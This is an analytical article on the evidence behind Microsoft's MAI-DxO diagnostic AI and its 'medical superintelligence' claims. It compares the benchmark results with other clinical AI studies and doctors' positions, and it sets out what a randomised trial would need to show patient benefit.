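On the published evidence, MAI-DxO is ready for a study with patients but not for routine care. King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told TechCrunch only that the technology was ready for evaluation in real-world conditions, though Suleyman, his chief executive, was more ambitious.

### What Microsoft means by "medical superintelligence"

Microsoft released a kind of manifesto alongside the *Science* paper. In it, TechCrunch reported, the company defines medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform today's strongest human-run health systems in both medical reasoning and coordination at every stage of care.

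That is a much higher standard than any in SDBench. A health system has specialists, nurses, laboratories and follow-up clinics, whereas Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone. Coordination in a hospital includes making sure a scan takes place, someone reads it and the patient comes back for treatment. In SDBench, scan results arrive at once, and the case ends when the doctor or program names a disease.

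박 reported that Suleyman called the result an important step towards medical superintelligence, and that Microsoft will bring its scattered health research teams together in Microsoft AI. Calling it a step is fair, because the study covers one part of the definition, reasoning about a diagnosis, and the system did well on it.

Microsoft also said in TechCrunch that it wants to move beyond tests of single tasks and work with clinicians and health systems to improve patient outcomes. The company and its critics agree that the evidence will eventually have to show that patients do better.

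### Suleyman's forecasts

Suleyman told The Verge, as quoted by Landymore in Futurism, that next year would bring "extremely impressive deployments of intelligent systems in production". In software, "in production" means in regular use rather than in testing. In the remarks Landymore quotes, Suleyman doesn't say which systems he means or what would make a deployment impressive.

He was more specific with TechCrunch. He expects AI for medical records to come close in 2027 to the kind of breakthrough it has already had in programming, with models that predict how a patient's record is likely to develop. He also expects health models to improve tenfold within two to three years. He can't have meant a tenfold rise in diagnostic accuracy, since the system already scores 83%.

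Suleyman is optimistic because of what he calls a flywheel, in which a company releases a model, finds and fixes its failures, and then releases a better one. He said this had happened with chatbots and then with programming, and that health would follow.

The comparison with programming is only partly convincing. A programmer can often run faulty code and see it fail within minutes, but a wrong diagnosis may take months to be discovered, and the hospital may never learn of it if the patient goes elsewhere. The failures that the company learns from would also harm patients. Predicting records is more promising in this respect, because researchers can hide the last year of an old record and check a model's forecast against it without putting anyone at risk.

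Suleyman has made similar forecasts before. The Nigerian site Tech Economy reported that in November 2025, when Microsoft set up a superintelligence team, he expected "a line of sight to medical superintelligence in the next two to three years". That forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because it gives a timeframe for having the technology in sight rather than for achieving it.

Spider's Web told its Polish readers that Suleyman thinks AI could equal doctors within a few years. This seems to conflict with the article's headline about AI crushing doctors, but it makes sense if equalling them means doing their whole job.

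The deployments Suleyman has in mind may not involve MAI-DxO. Microsoft is building a separate health model with the Mayo Clinic, and Olsen (2026) reported in *Mayo's latest AI bet* that the companies hope it will support earlier diagnoses and treatment planning. According to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*, Mayo will use the model in its own hospitals first, and wider use will depend on validation. If Mayo starts using it in 2027, Suleyman can reasonably say that his forecast came true, even if patients' health hasn't improved.

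### Why a correct diagnosis may not help

Several outlets pointed out that no one had tested the system on patients. EconoTimes also wrote that the simulations did not establish "treatment quality" or patient outcomes, which are separate from diagnostic accuracy.

A doctor can score worse on SDBench while giving a patient a better chance of surviving. Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department feverish and confused, with falling blood pressure. One doctor writes down "severe infection" and starts antibiotics within the hour. Another waits for test results before treating her, and correctly identifies an infected heart valve the next morning. On SDBench, the second doctor would be right, and the first would probably get a 3 out of 5, which counts as wrong.

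A correct diagnosis can also make no difference if there is no effective treatment or the patient would have had the same treatment anyway. The tests needed to reach it can also harm the patient. Peter Brodeur, a Harvard clinical fellow who works at Beth Israel Deaconess, raised this risk about a different AI model in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*. He said a model might get the diagnosis right but suggest "unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm".

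In other cases, the patient needs the right diagnosis to get effective treatment. The patient with scurvy whom GPT-5 misdiagnosed in Microsoft's study needed vitamin C, which is cheap and works quickly. Treatment for nerve damage would not have helped the bleeding gums. The 33.5-point lead on the emergency cases probably includes some patients like this. It also includes some whose treatment would have been the same under either diagnosis, and SDBench doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

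### What doctors' organisations want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, is not known to have commented on MAI-DxO. Landymore linked to an earlier Futurism article, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026), but it covers the AMA's objections to a different paper and dates from 4 September, seven weeks before the *Science* study.

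That paper was probably an article in the medical journal *JAMA* about autonomous AI and the future role of doctors. Its authors include the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and the technology investor Vinod Khosla.

The AMA's general position on AI can be applied to Microsoft's system. In June 2026 its members adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", as the AMA put it. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment", according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Another AMA announcement is titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

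In August the association followed this with a framework for doctors' work alongside AI. In it, the association accepts that technology will change individual tasks but insists that doctors remain central to patient care (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

One of the June resolutions includes a more practical test, a demand for "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy", as quoted in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a news report reposted on Awesome Capital's blog. MAI-DxO doesn't yet meet that test. Microsoft has published accuracy scores and much of the benchmark's code, but it has no safety data from patients because none have used the system.

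The AMA represents doctors, whose work AI might take over, so it has an interest in whether the system is judged ready. That interest doesn't weaken its demand for data, because a company can meet the demand by running trials. It is a better reason to question the principle that a doctor must always be in charge, which the AMA would presumably hold to even if a system did better alone. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reported the opposing view that "AI-assisted" care is not automatically the safer choice once AI alone is reliably better at a task.

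In late September, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reported doctors' angry response and a McKinsey estimate that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care.

No outside expert, including Yeşil, is known to have judged Microsoft's claim about medical superintelligence. The closest thing to a judgment comes from the debate over the *JAMA* article. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter expects that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, which many doctors had thought only people could do. But he thinks the *JAMA* article is too optimistic about technology because it neglects what doctors do for patients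 beyond diagnosing them and choosing treatments.

If Wachter is right, a system could outperform doctors in every diagnostic comparison and still be far from replacing them. He concedes that nobody knows how large the part of medicine beyond diagnosis is, or how long patients will keep valuing it.

### An earlier test on real emergency records

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess had published another comparison of AI and doctors in *Science* on 30 April 2026. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, in six experiments. One used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients, and the graders didn't know which answers came from the model, according to Hoodline (2026).

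Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explained that the researchers tested the model at three points in each patient's visit, from triage, when staff decide how urgently someone needs care, to admission. At triage, the model scored 67%, the figure Semafor reported, while the two experienced hospital doctors scored 55% and 50%. The gap narrowed as more information entered the record.

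One patient had a blood clot and was getting worse despite treatment. The doctors suspected that the blood-thinning drugs had failed. The model picked out a history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, and correctly suggested that lupus had inflamed the patient's lungs.

This experiment avoids one weakness of SDBench, since no gatekeeper invented findings and the model worked from notes that staff had written. But the sample was small. At triage the model was right in about 51 cases, and the better of the two doctors in about 42. The margin of error on the model's score alone is nearly 11 points either way. The model also read only what others had chosen to record, whereas MAI-DxO has to ask its own questions.

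The patients had already gone home or been admitted to a ward when the model read their notes. The Slop News, a website that reported the triage scores, wrongly said the test took place in "live clinical conditions". Fortune's headline, in Angelo (2026), *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, also made a comparison on old records sound like one made during patient care.

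The researchers wanted trials with patients before anyone relied on the model. Adam Rodman, a senior author, thought triage was one of the places such models could be most useful, because information there is plentiful but messy, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*.

### Studies with patients

Google has got further than Microsoft in testing its system with patients. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes a study of Google's AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess. One hundred adults typed their symptoms into a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, which is for problems that need prompt attention but are not emergencies. They then discussed the possible diagnoses with their own clinician.

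This is apparently the study that *The Lancet* published in October. The Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report places the study in emergency departments, probably because the Ukrainian phrases for urgent and emergency care are nearly the same.

A doctor supervised each chat and could step in. The number of interruptions was one of the main measures of safety, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* reported "strong indications of safety". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better with AMIE than without it. It was also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 100 patients had been harmed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

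Google's next study has a stronger design. Google is running a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American company that provides care by video and phone. Chance decides who gets the AI, which makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference in their health would probably be due to the AI. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing, and no results are known.

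A smaller piece of evidence comes from *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026), which enrolled patients as they arrived and compared an older OpenAI model with the doctors. The model took a good history and agreed moderately well with the doctors about diagnosis, but it leaned towards admitting people and ordering more tests. Microsoft's cases could not reveal this kind of error, because every patient in them was ill enough to need investigating. MAI-DxO may not make the same mistake, since one of its panel members is assigned to veto wasteful tests.

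The other result, summarised by Xi (2026) in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, is more encouraging. Taylor and colleagues studied a tool that advises triage nurses in a working department. Nurses using it more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. The tool does a much narrower job than MAI-DxO, which may be part of why a hospital could use it.

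Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, evaluated triage by an AI tool that gives medical advice to the public and found that it mishandled referrals to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who was not involved in the work, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes"; many people in an emergency waiting room are near those extremes.

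### What Microsoft plans in Boston

Reuters wrote that the researchers would next test how well MAI-DxO triages patients in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess, while Begeek wrote that they would compare its advice with doctors'. Both descriptions fit the account King gave TechCrunch. Patients will receive the hospital's usual care, from triage through examination and treatment to the decision about whether they can safely go home. Those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO, and the researchers will compare its recommendations, which can include triage, with the doctors'.

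The study's settings will probably include both urgent care and the emergency department, though the Ukrainian text doesn't clearly distinguish the two here either. King expects it to be the largest study of its kind, but no known report gives the number of patients.

박 wrote that the study was already starting, but may have meant only the agreement with the hospital, because the Korean verb can mean setting up a project as well as enrolling patients. EconoTimes noted that Microsoft had given no start date. As of late October 2026, the study was prospective in design, but there was no evidence that it had enrolled anyone.

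Testing with real patients should fill several gaps in the present evidence. Patients will describe their symptoms in their own words, and some will turn out to have nothing serious, so the researchers can begin to count false alarms. The researchers will also see how many people give up on the chat or leave out something important.

But the study, as King described it, can't show that MAI-DxO improves anyone's health. All the patients get ordinary care, and the system's advice doesn't change it. This protects them from the system's mistakes but also keeps them from benefiting when it is right. The hospital also can't measure real savings, because nobody will order the system's recommended tests in place of the doctors'.

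Even accuracy will be hard to judge when MAI-DxO and the doctor disagree. Suppose MAI-DxO suspects lupus and the doctor suspects a chest infection. The doctor treats the infection and never orders a test for lupus, so the researchers may not find out which diagnosis was right. They could follow patients for several months and ask independent specialists to review each disagreement, but the published descriptions mention only a comparison with the doctors. If the researchers treated the doctors' view as the correct answer, the system could never score higher than the doctors.

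It would also help to test the base model on its own in Boston. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on Microsoft's simulated emergency cases with or without the orchestrator's panel, according to TechCrunch. A good result in Boston might therefore owe little to the orchestrator.

The table sets the planned study beside the others.

| Study | System | Patients or records | Design | Evidence about patients' health |
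|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess, April 2026 | o1-preview | 76 past emergency records | Comparison with two doctors, blinded grading | None |
| Google and Beth Israel Deaconess | AMIE | 100 urgent-care patients | Prospective, no comparison group | Safety during the chat |
| *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians* | ChatGPT-4 | Walk-in emergency patients | Prospective comparison with doctors | None known |
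| Taylor and colleagues (through Xi) | Triage support for nurses | Patients in a working emergency department | Evaluation of a tool in use | Better triage and shorter flow times |
| Google and Included Health | Conversational AI | Patients in virtual care across the US | Randomised, ongoing | No results known |
| Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess | MAI-DxO | Not announced | Prospective, alongside usual care, planned | None possible if the advice goes unused |

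Half of these studies involve the same Boston teaching hospital, which has plenty of specialists. That makes it a poor place to test King's main argument. He told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply. This is the best argument for moving quickly, since a patient who can't see a doctor might be better off with an imperfect system than with none.

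### What it would take to show a benefit

To find out whether MAI-DxO makes patients healthier, researchers would have to let some doctors use its advice, withhold it from others at random, and follow the patients of both. Such a trial has to be large because most patients recover whatever happens. Suppose 5% of emergency patients come to serious harm within a month under usual care, and the system's advice would reduce that to 4%. These rates are invented, but a benefit of that size would be well worth having. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual statistical standard, each group would need about

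7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700 patients,

or more than 13,000 in all. A smaller trial could still detect intermediate effects, such as a shorter wait for the right treatment.

Microsoft is unlikely to have results from a trial like this by the end of 2027, given that it had not announced a start date even for the preliminary study. If hospitals deploy such systems next year, as Suleyman expects, they will probably do so without knowing how they affect patients' health. They could still find out by introducing the system in a few departments at a time, in random order, and comparing patients there with patients in departments that don't have it yet.
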